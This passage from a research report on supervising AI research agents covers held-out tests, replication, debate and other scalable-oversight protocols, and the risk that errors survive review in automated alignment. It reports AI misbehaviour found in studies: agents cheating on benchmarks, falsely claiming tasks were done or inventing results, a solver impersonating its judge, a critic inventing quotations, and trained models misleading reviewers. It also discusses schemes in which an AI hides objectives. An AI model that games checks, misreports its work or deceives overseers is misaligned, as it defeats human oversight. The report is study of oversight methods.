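For all ten behaviours, the top-scoring method also improved the model on the held-out benchmark. For further testing, Chen and colleagues picked whichever of the leading methods did best on that benchmark. Because the benchmark was then no longer a fair test of the chosen methods, they ran Petri, in which an AI model holds conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The chosen methods beat the baseline for almost every behaviour and length of conversation, and they also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as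 large.

Good results on several held-out tests are much stronger evidence than a single score. When Chen and colleagues had agents optimise for only one benchmark, the resulting methods did not generalise. But the tests are all proxies for how a model will behave in use, and some are scored by AI models, which an apprentice could learn to fool.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven behaviours that the researchers worked on. The comparison favoured the agents, which tried roughly 150 methods per behaviour and reported the best, while the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. Still, the result suggests that a mentor with good tests can get useful methods from an apprentice without supplying the ideas.

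The AI monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods the researchers reported came from a cheating attempt. The true rate could be higher because the monitors may have missed some cheating. Chen and colleagues also warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

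In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap on the Petri audits, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This result is more encouraging than that of the earlier production trial, but the agent had been optimising for these audits, so the 65% does not come from a held-out test.

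### Right predictions with wrong explanations

An apprentice may predict a result correctly but misunderstand why it happens. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, gave AI agents a simulated light detector buried in ice and asked them to find a way to tell muons from electrons by when the particles' light arrives.

Three agents independently chose nearly the same measurement. They calculated what share of a particle's light arrived in roughly the first quarter of the time between the first and last light. At a distance of 10 metres, the share was 92% for electrons and 69% for muons. The agents explained that electrons produce a sharper initial flash.

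Their own data contradicted this explanation. Within one nanosecond of the first light, the detector received 37% of the light from muons and 17% of the light from electrons, so muons produce the sharper flash. The electrons had scored higher because they produce much more light in total, including a few very late arrivals that stretch the whole period, so most of the light falls into its first quarter. At 25 metres the difference disappeared, with both particles at 51%.

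A held-out test at 10 metres would not have revealed the mistake, because the measurement does separate the particles at that distance and new simulations there would have confirmed the separation. Eulig found results that looked right but had the physics wrong in 4 of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and in 3 of 8 runs with two other models. The study is small and covers only one simulated experiment, so these rates may not apply elsewhere.

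Eulig proposes testing a claim under conditions just outside those the agent used. The mentor doesn't need to know the right explanation to do this, and it exposed the claims that the agents had generalised too far. To catch the other faulty claims, Eulig recalculated the results with a measurement already known to work. A mentor facing a new problem may not have such a measurement.

How much a wrong explanation matters depends on how the mentor plans to use the result. An engineer who will only place the detector 10 metres away can safely use the measurement, but one who wants to build a larger detector needs to know why it works or test it at every distance that matters. A mentor can also ask the apprentice to predict where an effect should weaken or vanish, and then test it there.

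### Counting copies as replications

Scientists trust a finding more when several studies agree, but this makes sense only if the studies are at least partly independent. Suppose a claim has a 30% chance of being true, and a study supports a true claim 80% of the time and a false one 20% of the time. One supportive study raises the probability to about 63%. Three independent supportive studies raise it to about 96%. If two of the three just repeat the other's result, the probability is still about 63%.

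AI systems could produce many copies of the same claim. One system might publish it, a second might find it in a literature search and repeat it, and a third might cite both. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) uses the term "replication laundering" for the danger that such copies will pass as independent replications.

The literature these systems start from is already too positive, because researchers publish successes more readily than failures. Chauhan measures this with a "null result gap", the share of hypotheses that the literature presents as successful minus the share that are true or replicate. In psychology, about 92% of published hypotheses appear successful, but only about 36% of findings held up in a well-known replication project, a gap of 0.56. Chauhan's rough estimates are 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology.

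One of Chauhan's examples is ego depletion, the idea that using self-control temporarily exhausts it. Early papers report many successful experiments, but a large study across several laboratories found little support for the effect. An AI system that retrieved only the early papers could recommend ego depletion as a promising basis for new research, and its report would then become one more paper supporting the effect.

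Chauhan also estimates that the stages of an AI research system could together amplify the bias by a factor of about 2.2. This is the product of three assumed effects (1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2), and nobody has measured it in a working system. The argument that copies are not independent evidence does not depend on this estimate.

A mentor should count the separate data sets behind a claim rather than the papers. Systems such as Kosmos make this easier by linking each statement to its source, but the mentor may have to follow several citations to reach the original experiment. Even separate experiments can share an error if the same AI model designed and analysed them all.

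### Reports of success without evidence

Sometimes there is no result to replicate because the apprentice never did the work. Claude told Schwartz that it had finished the first stage of his physics project when it had done only half the tasks. An agent may also report that a model has finished training although the run crashed, or quote an accuracy that appears nowhere in its records.

EviBound, a 2025 framework for research agents, checks an agent's claim that a task is complete against recorded evidence. Before the work starts, a program checks that the agent has specified what evidence would count as success. Afterwards, it looks up the recorded run and accepts the claim only if the run finished and the promised files exist.

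A mentor can apply the same rule without special software or subject expertise by asking for the log and output file behind each number. These show only that the agent ran something and saved the output. Code that implements the wrong method can still finish normally and produce every requested file. The evidence must also come from a system the agent cannot edit, because an agent that invents a result could also invent the log.

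### Which claims to replicate first

Few mentors can replicate everything. They should usually begin with reproduction, which may take only a few minutes of computing if the apprentice has saved its code, data and random seeds. If they cannot reproduce the apprentice's numbers, a new experiment would be premature.

Replication is worth paying for when its expected benefit exceeds its cost. Ignoring false alarms, this means

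p × d × L > C,

where p is the probability that the claim is wrong, d is the probability that the replication would expose the error, L is the loss the mentor would then avoid, and C is the cost of the replication.

Suppose a laboratory is about to spend $100,000 following up a synthesis statement from Kosmos. In the evaluation, 8 of 19 such statements (42%) were wrong. If a replication would catch 80% of errors, it would save about $34,000 on average, so the laboratory should be willing to pay several thousand dollars for one. For a data-analysis statement, with an error rate of 15% and $5,000 at stake, the expected saving is about $600. False alarms reduce these savings, because the laboratory may abandon a correct claim when a replication wrongly fails.

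Error rates differ greatly by type of claim. If Kosmos's evaluators had checked 20 statements at random, they would have found about four errors on average. If they had checked only the 19 synthesis statements, they would have found eight. Checking the synthesis statements would be a better use of time unless each took more than twice as long to check as an average statement.

A mentor should also move a claim up the list if many later results depend on it, or if it rests on very few observations. OpenAI claims to have found binders for all five protein targets, but the count would fall to four if the single success with TrkA turned out to be a mistake. Remaking and retesting that one binder would cost a tiny fraction of what the original experiment did.

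Some claims would take too much time or money to replicate before the mentor has to decide. A laboratory cannot repeat a ten-year patient study before approving next month's experiment. But it can test a consequence of the claim that is cheaper to check, such as a change in a blood test that should appear within weeks, before committing more money.

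## Debate: letting AI systems argue before a weaker judge

A mentor who must decide whether to accept an apprentice's claim before anyone can replicate it could ask a second AI system to look for faults in it. If the apprentice then defends its work, the mentor has to judge an argument between two systems that may both know more than the mentor does. This setup, called debate, is one approach to scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems that may outperform their supervisors. The AI systems argue opposing sides, and a weaker judge, either a person or another AI model, decides which side is right.

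Testing such a method is hard because nobody can score the judge's decisions without knowing the right answers. Researchers get around this with sandwiching. They choose a task that experts can do, have non-experts attempt it with an AI system's help, and score the non-experts against the experts. If non-experts judge 55% of research claims correctly alone and 75% with help, while experts judge 95% correctly, the help has closed half the gap. Most debate experiments simplify this design by replacing the experts with an answer key, and often the non-experts with a weaker AI model.

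### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) originally proposed this method in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. Because only one system can win, each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

Suppose a judge asks two debaters where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge can decide without hearing about beaches or prices, as long as each debater raises its best objection at every turn. Similarly, a beginner can guess which of two Go professionals is stronger by seeing who wins a game between them.

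The method depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, an AI system that learns to win debates should learn to tell the truth. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as something to test for each kind of question and each kind of judge.

Debate is closely related to interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover about a calculation the verifier could not do itself. Irving and colleagues model the judge as an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Such a judge can check answers to problems in the class NP, where correct answers come with short, easily checked proofs. If two debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of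 memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP. It includes, for example, determining who would win a game of Go with perfect play, if the number of moves is reasonably limited. But the theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and real debaters run into problems without it.

### From 1,024 steps to one

Suppose an apprentice reports that there are 173 prime numbers from 1 to 1,024. The full argument has 1,024 steps, one for each number, and the mentor doesn't want to go through them all. The true count is 172, because the apprentice has wrongly counted 1,003 as prime. A critic that knows this can lead the mentor to the error:

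1. The apprentice splits its count into 97 primes from 1 to 512 and 76 from 513 to 1,024. The mentor checks that 97 + 76 = 173.
2. The critic disputes the 76. The apprentice splits it into 38 primes from 513 to 768 and 38 from 769 to 1,024, and the critic disputes the 38 in the upper range.
3. They continue in this way, and each round halves the disputed range. After ten rounds only the number 1,003 is left.
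4. The critic points out that 1,003 = 17 × 59, which the mentor can confirm by multiplying.

The apprentice could try to hide the extra prime in a different range, but if the total is wrong, at least one of the two halves must be wrong. The mentor does ten additions and one multiplication. Doubling the length of the argument adds only one round, so an argument with about a million steps takes 20 rounds.

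The same method works for a long calculation in which each step depends on the one before. The apprentice states the intermediate result at the halfway point, and the critic says whether the first error comes before or after it. They repeat this on the half the critic picks until they reach a single step where they agree on the input but disagree on the output.

Ordinary arguments don't split so neatly, but a critic can still narrow them down. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from code review. A critic claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The programmer, also an AI system, defends the function by tracing it step by step, and the critic disputes one step, a call to a software library. The programmer cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the installed version differs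 from the documented one. The judge can look up which version is installed without understanding the rest of the code.

Irving and colleagues imagine a judge ruling on a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. The critic must name the first mistake, so it cannot keep moving its objection to another line. The dispute might narrow to a single inference about "free functors" and "left adjoints", and the judge might be able to see whether the conclusion follows without knowing what those terms mean. Irving and colleagues were unsure whether people could do this reliably.

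In their own first experiment, which was much simpler, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar each chose three of the pixels, the honest debater won 88.9% of games. The liar had to commit to one false digit in advance. When it could adapt its answer during the game, the honest debater won only 74.4%.

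### When neither debater can find the flaw

The critic in the prime-counting example could win because it could test every number. In 2020 Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, reported experiments with human debaters and judges on physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often build what they call an obfuscated argument, which has a fatal error that is very hard for anyone to locate.

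Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a code-breaking challenge. A quick test shows that the number is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors, which nobody has published. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but cannot tell which. If it guesses, the dishonest debater splits that range in the same way, and the honest debater has to guess again. They almost certainly end at a small range with no factor in it, so the judge sides with the dishonest debater.

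Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a real debate, because the honest debater could explain to the judge why factors are so hard to find. The physics arguments worried them more. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every question they had studied. The debater supports the false answer with a reasonable-sounding claim that has about an even chance of being true even if the answer is wrong, then supports that claim in the same way, and so on. The false answer soon rests on many plausible claims, some of them false, and the honest debater can't quickly find out which.

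Random checks help little. If one step in 1,024 is wrong and the judge checks 100 steps at random, the judge will find the error about 10% of the time. The judge also cannot reject every long argument that the critic says has a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest critic can say the same about a correct proof. Random checks usually won't distinguish the correct proof from the obfuscated argument, because nearly every step in the obfuscated argument is also right.

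Debate may also fail to bring out what the apprentice knows. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer without being able to write an argument that a layperson could check step by step. Their confidence may come from having seen many similar cases. An apprentice with such sound intuitions could lose a debate because it cannot turn them into short, checkable claims.

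### Asking for probabilities instead of a flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a different game, prover–estimator debate, so that the critic doesn't have to locate the flaw:

1. The prover breaks its claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it considers wrong and says whether the estimate is too high or too low.
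4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim, until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge.

If the prover named the right direction, it gains in proportion to the size of the estimator's error. If it named the wrong one, it loses. Before the last round, the game compares the estimator's probabilities with those it gives later, so only the last round needs a person.

Suppose a claim depends on ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which one. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 when the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false, so its average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Under the original rules, the critic would have to attack one subclaim and would be wrong nine times out of ten. Under the new rules, the estimator can maintain that the whole claim is false without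 saying where the error is, and the prover gains nothing on average by hiding it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a suitable estimator always exists and needs only moderately more computing than the prover if each round has few subclaims. Their bound on the estimator's size includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

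An honest prover can count on winning only if it knows the right answer to every subclaim it raises and its argument is stable. An argument is stable with parameter ρ if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing.

Suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ is 4. If each favourable study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of failing, even if the errors tend to occur together. An argument that needs all of its ten subclaims has a ρ of 10, so a 1% chance of error in each subclaim could add up to a 10% chance that the conclusion fails. The honest prover's guaranteed reward also shrinks by a factor of ρ with each further round.

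Most mathematical proofs are unstable in this sense, since one wrong step can ruin them. An honest prover that can find only an unstable argument may lose even though it is right. The method therefore has a higher false alarm rate in exchange for a lower miss rate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest asking for Lean proofs of any mathematical subclaims and debating only the fuzzier claims.

These results concern average rewards during training, so they don't guarantee that the judge will be right about any particular claim. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three researchers, now co-authors of the paper, found and fixed the error.

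### Rewinding a single AI system

Debate needs at least one side to argue for the truth. A mentor who distrusts every available model may not be able to count on this. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, October 2026) describes a protocol that uses only one untrusted AI system. The verifier saves the system's state, asks a question, restores the saved state and asks a different question. The system doesn't remember its first answer, so it can't adapt the second to fit. Barnes and Christiano similarly let a debater cross-examine a saved copy of its opponent.

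The protocol works for robust calculations, whose output stays the same even if a small share of the individual judgments change. Suppose a company wants to know whether a large set of records shows a breach of the law, and errors in up to 1% of the judgments about single documents would not change the answer. A false answer would then require errors in more than 1% of the judgments, and checking 300 of them at random would expose at least one error about 95% of the time.

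In a small experiment, Guan and colleagues used an image classifier to make the judgments. The largest calculation contained about 67 million judgments, of which the verifier typically had to check about 76. However, the protocol requires the whole calculation to be written out in advance as a network of simple logical operations, so it would suit a fixed screening procedure much better than an open-ended research argument. It also fails if the AI system can leave itself notes somewhere the verifier doesn't rewind.

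### Human judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 human judgments in five experiments for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten unfamiliar developments in science and technology, with one true and one false statement in each pair. One pair was about whether American policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic flights or only supported exploratory research. The participants were not experts, and about half began with a correct belief about the general topic, such as whether supersonic airliners had ever existed, while the rest began with a false one.

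Each participant picked one of two statements, read a debate and picked again. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and each side had three turns of up to 100 words. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, one AI system argued for one of the statements and the judge could ask it questions. The consultant defended the false statement in some sessions and the true one in others.

| Condition | Right before | Right after |
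|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement from debate is unlikely to be due to chance. It is less clear that debate beats consultancy, because the debate group started lower and had more room to improve. Judging by the percentages, there were about 92 participants in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. With samples that small, chance could explain the difference between their final scores.

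A mentor would also want a much more accurate judge. After reading a debate, participants were still wrong 42% of the time on questions with two options, where guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. Voting was more accurate, although Carro and colleagues calculated those results by grouping judgments from the other experiments. Letting participants discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy.

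Participants were right more often when they were very confident. Across all the debates they judged, including those they later discussed in groups, 61% of judgments were right. Among the 28% of judgments made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75% were right. A mentor could therefore act on a debate only when they are very sure of their judgment, and otherwise look for other evidence.

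Weaker AI models were not good substitutes for the human judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be chance. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The facts were probably in the larger models' training data, so a debate could add little. Some panels of AI judges did worse after discussion. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%, as judges in the minority gave up correct answers to agree with the rest. But discussion helped panels of seven judges drawn from different models.

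The experiment tested knowledge of facts, and no outside experts checked the statements. A person can correct a false belief about supersonic airliners after reading one good counterargument, but judging a new proof or an unfamiliar analysis usually takes several steps of reasoning.

### Training a solver against a critic

Developers can also use debates to train an apprentice. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge scores a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more common. If the model becomes better than the judge, it can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which is a form of reward hacking.

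Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, added a critic when training a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. The same model learned to play both solver and critic, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was the judge. The judge read the solution and the critique, then voted eight times on whether the solver's answer was right. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the true answers only to measure progress, except in one comparison run where they rewarded the model for matching them.

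Without a critic, the solver soon learned to fool the judge, and its scores kept rising while its accuracy fell. It began to insert text that impersonated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training it did this about 90% of the time. The judge's assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the judge stayed about as reliable as it had been at the start for much longer, and the solver stayed near its best accuracy.

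| Training method | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on true answers (the "performance gap recovered"), but this was a gain of only two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues care more that accuracy held up as training continued. A developer without true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they don't know when to stop training before accuracy falls.

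In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach the players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

Even with the limit, the critic did not behave like the honest opponent in the theory. The researchers instructed it to confirm correct solutions but rewarded it for winning, and by late in training it rarely conceded. It pointed out real gaps but also quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often failed to catch them. With this weaker judge, letting the solver reply improved both the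 judge's decisions and the solver's accuracy.

In a separate trial, Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the truth, whether or not the solution was right. The model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it learned to persuade the judge only slowly. This weakens the hope that the truth will be easier to argue for. A critic that can tell whether a solution is right may still fail to convince its mentor.

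### When a critic is worth having

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied debate without any training. One model proposed an answer to a programming or logic problem, and a critic, which was free to agree, gave its opinion. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its answer without a critic. Elasky and colleagues measured the judge with macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

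They tried five pairings of models. In three, the critic raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points, although one gain fell to about 7 points when the judge had simpler instructions. In the other two, the critic made no measurable difference.

Two things set the successful pairings apart. The critic was clearly better than the judge when each assessed answers alone, and the judge checked what the critic said. These judges did their own checking in at least 91% of the correct decisions that the researchers reviewed from full debates. In one failed pairing, the figure was 67% to 82% without a critic and only 16% to 31% with one, because the judge mostly summarised the critic's opinion as if it were a witness statement.

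The main benefit was a lower miss rate. In the three successful pairings, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges rejected about as many right answers as before. If 30 of 100 results are wrong and a mentor has a false alarm rate of 10%, a critic that lowers the mentor's miss rate from 40% to 30% reduces the share of accepted results that are wrong from 16% to 12.5%.

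Almost all the gain came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument changed few decisions. Elasky and colleagues therefore suggest a shorter procedure, in which an independent critic checks the answer once and the judge reads the answer and the critique. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second consultant did not give the same benefit, because the second consultant was another advocate and did not check the answer.

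### Letting the two sides agree

Debaters who must defend fixed positions can't admit that the other side is right. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), they can. Two AI consultants who disagree look for the crux, the specific premise or step behind their disagreement. After each exchange, either may keep its answer or adopt the other's. The judge reads the discussion and decides.

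Jiang and colleagues used 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which the two consultants disagreed and one was right. The judges were small models that answered only about 20% correctly on their own. Their accuracy was 62.1% with disagreement resolution, 57.0% when they read independent advice from both consultants, and 49.2% with debate.

The judge contributed very little to this apparently clear win over debate. The consultants reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and one judge whose decisions the researchers counted accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. The method therefore depends mainly on whether the consultants persuade each other of the right answer. Before any discussion, the stronger consultant in each pair had been right on 64.6% of these questions on average. A mentor who followed that consultant every time would have done slightly better than the judges.

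The consultants sometimes agreed on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. Once they agree, the mentor no longer sees the disagreement that might have revealed a problem. A mentor who uses this method should record the consultants' first answers and treat a question as doubtful if those answers differ, even if the consultants later agree.

In another comparison, using one pair of consultants, disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 percentage points for the weakest judges but did worse by 3.7 and 2.8 points for two stronger groups. The stronger judges apparently learned something from open argument that they missed when the consultants settled the disagreement for them.

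### Why the results conflict

The experiments differ in ways that affect whether a judge has anything to gain from a debate.

| Study | Judge | Task | Trained to win? | Effect of debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | People | True or false statements about technology | No | 16 points more accurate than before the debate |
| Carro and colleagues | AI models | The same | No | Small gains for some, losses for others |
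| Elasky and colleagues | AI models | Programming and logic | No | 7 to 16 points over consultancy in three pairings, none in two |
| Kenton and colleagues | An AI model | Mathematics | Yes | The solver gains 2 points and the judge stays reliable |
| Jiang and colleagues | AI models | Expert multiple-choice questions | No | 8 points worse than independent advice |

How much debate helps depends heavily on what the judge can see. In several early experiments, the debaters had read a story and the judge hadn't, so the debaters could help by quoting the relevant lines. Elasky and colleagues note that the advantage of debate shrinks when the judge can read the story too. In research, a mentor who has no time to read the apprentice's code is like the judge without the story, and a critic can help by pointing to the line that matters. A mentor who has read a whole proof without understanding it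 has already seen everything the critic could quote, and needs help with the reasoning.

The critic must also be better than the judge at spotting errors, which explains why some AI judges gained nothing from critics of about their own ability. But if the critic is far better, the judge may be unable to follow its argument and have to take its word. Carro and colleagues think debate may work best when the critic is moderately better than the judge, though the large improvement among their human judges doesn't quite fit this view.

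Training debaters to win changes how they behave. An untrained critic mostly gives its actual assessment of the answer, so one statement is usually enough. A trained critic looks for arguments that will persuade the particular judge, so the answer's author may need a chance to reply. Results from untrained debaters are therefore weak evidence of how well a mentor would cope with a trained debater that bluffs.

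A mentor can test whether a critic is useful by trying it on old work with known answers. Suppose the mentor reads 40 past results, of which 20 are wrong, and accepts 12 of the wrong ones. If the critic alone would have accepted only 6 of the wrong ones, without rejecting more correct results than the mentor did, it catches errors the mentor misses. The mentor should then judge a fresh set of results with known answers, this time with the critic's help, to see whether the critic improves the mentor's own judgment.

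### Debates about real research

All of these experiments used questions with known answers so that the researchers could score the judges. They don't show how well a mentor would judge a debate about a new research result. The answer to a multiple-choice question is one of the options, and at least one side can usually defend it. In research, both sides may be wrong, or the evidence may be too weak to settle the question.

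A debate can't make up for missing evidence. Irving and colleagues point out that it is useless to debate whether a coin landed on heads if nobody can reveal the coin. A debate also can't replace a laboratory test of a new protein, though it might help the mentor choose which protein to test first.

Irving and colleagues also warn that the halving method breaks down for simulations with random steps. A dishonest debater could choose the random outcomes so that every step looks plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely. The judge would inspect one step, find nothing wrong, and accept the result. Many simulations in biology and climate science have random steps.

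Sandwiching could bring the experiments closer to what mentors do. Mathematicians who don't specialise in the problems could judge the AI-written solutions from the second round of First Proof. Some of the mathematicians would have a debate to read and others wouldn't, and researchers could compare both groups' verdicts with the referees'. The solution that confused "everywhere" with "almost everywhere" would be a good test of whether a critic can find such an error and explain it to an outsider. A realistic experiment would need to include debaters that have learned to win and some that defend a wrong solution.

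Fuzzy tasks are harder to study. Kenton et al. and Elasky et al. both say debate would be most useful on these tasks, but neither group has tested it there. If experts disagree about whether a research idea deserves funding, researchers have no agreed answer against which to score the judge. They could wait to see which ideas succeed, but that may take years, and they would learn nothing about the ideas that nobody funded.

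## Which errors survive review

When an error gets past every check, the result looks correct to the mentor. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (May 2026), Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving argue that a large body of AI research could contain many such errors even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone. They wrote the paper at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body.

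In their example, a developer's current AI model works with human researchers to find out whether its successor is scheming, which here means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Together they produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the successor is not scheming. If the risk looks low enough, the developer deploys the successor, which then helps assess the model after it.

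Bowkis and colleagues study one way this plan could fail, in which a developer has not made its model safe but sincerely believes it has. They set aside two other problems, that the current model might sabotage the research and that nobody might find a way to make the successor safe.

### The argument

Their argument has five main premises:

1. A safety assessment depends on fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed.
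2. Developers train AI systems for human approval, so the errors that remain tend to be ones that reviewers miss.
3. AI systems make some mistakes that people would not, and reviewers may not know to look for them.
4. Related models share errors, so many of their results can be wrong for the same reason.
5. Researchers cannot safely discover these errors by trial and error.

If all five are true, an assessment could look sound, pass extensive human review and still be badly wrong.

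Many fuzzy tasks don't cause this problem because people judge them reliably. People recognise pictures of buses, for example, even though it is hard to define exactly what makes something a picture of a bus. They are much less reliable at judging which scientific ideas to believe. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, without good evidence that it existed.

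Safety researchers cannot put a possibly dangerous model in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens. They measure something else, such as its answers to questions designed to test honesty, and it is hard to judge how well the results predict its behaviour in use.

Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent making a mistake that people would be unlikely to make. The agent names a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test to the model being tested. A reviewer could fix this in seconds but might never think to check the file names.

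A mentor also cannot single out the fuzzy parts of a project for closer inspection. Pfau points out in an online comment that even a crisp task such as writing code involves dozens of small judgments, including what to plot and which patterns to mention.

### Why trial and error does not help here

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) compares safety research to drug testing. Testing a drug on cells in a dish is safe but may not predict its effects on patients. Testing it on patients is far more informative, but a deadly drug will have killed them by the time anyone finds out.

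Developers can usually find out whether a training method makes a model more productive by trying it and measuring the model's performance. If the method is bad, they lose only some time and money. But the most direct test of whether a superintelligent system is safe would be to release it, and if developers had wrongly judged it safe, they might have no chance to correct the mistake.

Most mentors are in a much better position. If a laboratory makes a protein that doesn't bind, it has wasted a little material and knows that the design failed. The argument applies to other research to the extent that acting on a wrong result would cause irreversible harm before anyone noticed the mistake.

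### How training for approval can hide errors

Suppose an apprentice makes 100 obvious errors and 100 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90 of the obvious errors and 20 of the subtle ones. Training discourages the errors that reviewers catch, so it would remove those and leave 10 obvious errors and 80 subtle ones.

| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Caught | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
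| Before training | 100 | 100 | 110 | 90 | 45% |
| After training | 10 | 80 | 25 | 65 | 72% |

The training has helped, since fewer errors get through. But a mentor who still assumes that reviewers miss 45% of errors will estimate from the 25 they caught that they missed about 20, when they actually missed 65.

In this example, the apprentice only learns to avoid some of its errors, but it might also learn to make the rest more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024) tested whether this happens in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people are expected to rate highly. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. Human reviewers then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program.

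Reviewers approved more of the models' work after the models were trained, although the work was barely more accurate. In one of the two story experiments, the share of errors they missed rose from 41% to 65%. In the programming experiment, it rose by 18 percentage points. The trained models invented supporting evidence for wrong answers and wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests reviewers tended to use.

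These results now look much weaker. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that the software had cut the stories so short that, in about 86% to 88% of cases, the model could not have worked out the right answer. The separate model that scored the answers was not given the stories, so it could reward an answer only for sounding right.

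Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the story experiments with full stories and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer gained reward by becoming less accurate. With the newer model and shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising scores and falling accuracy did not return. They did not repeat the study with human reviewers, and they do not dispute that training for approval creates an incentive to mislead.

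Later evidence supports parts of the premise. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, a model trained against an AI judge learned to fool it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models in political conversations with 76,977 people. The training and prompting methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. But these methods were meant to increase persuasion, which most developers do not deliberately train for.

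People can also reward the wrong features when no model is being trained. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) tended to treat dense answers with many references as good, even when the references were irrelevant or not credible. A model trained on such ratings could learn to add references without learning to choose better ones. These studies show a clear incentive to produce convincing errors, but they do not measure how often it affects research or how many of the resulting errors an expert reviewer would miss.

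### The arithmetic of two checkers

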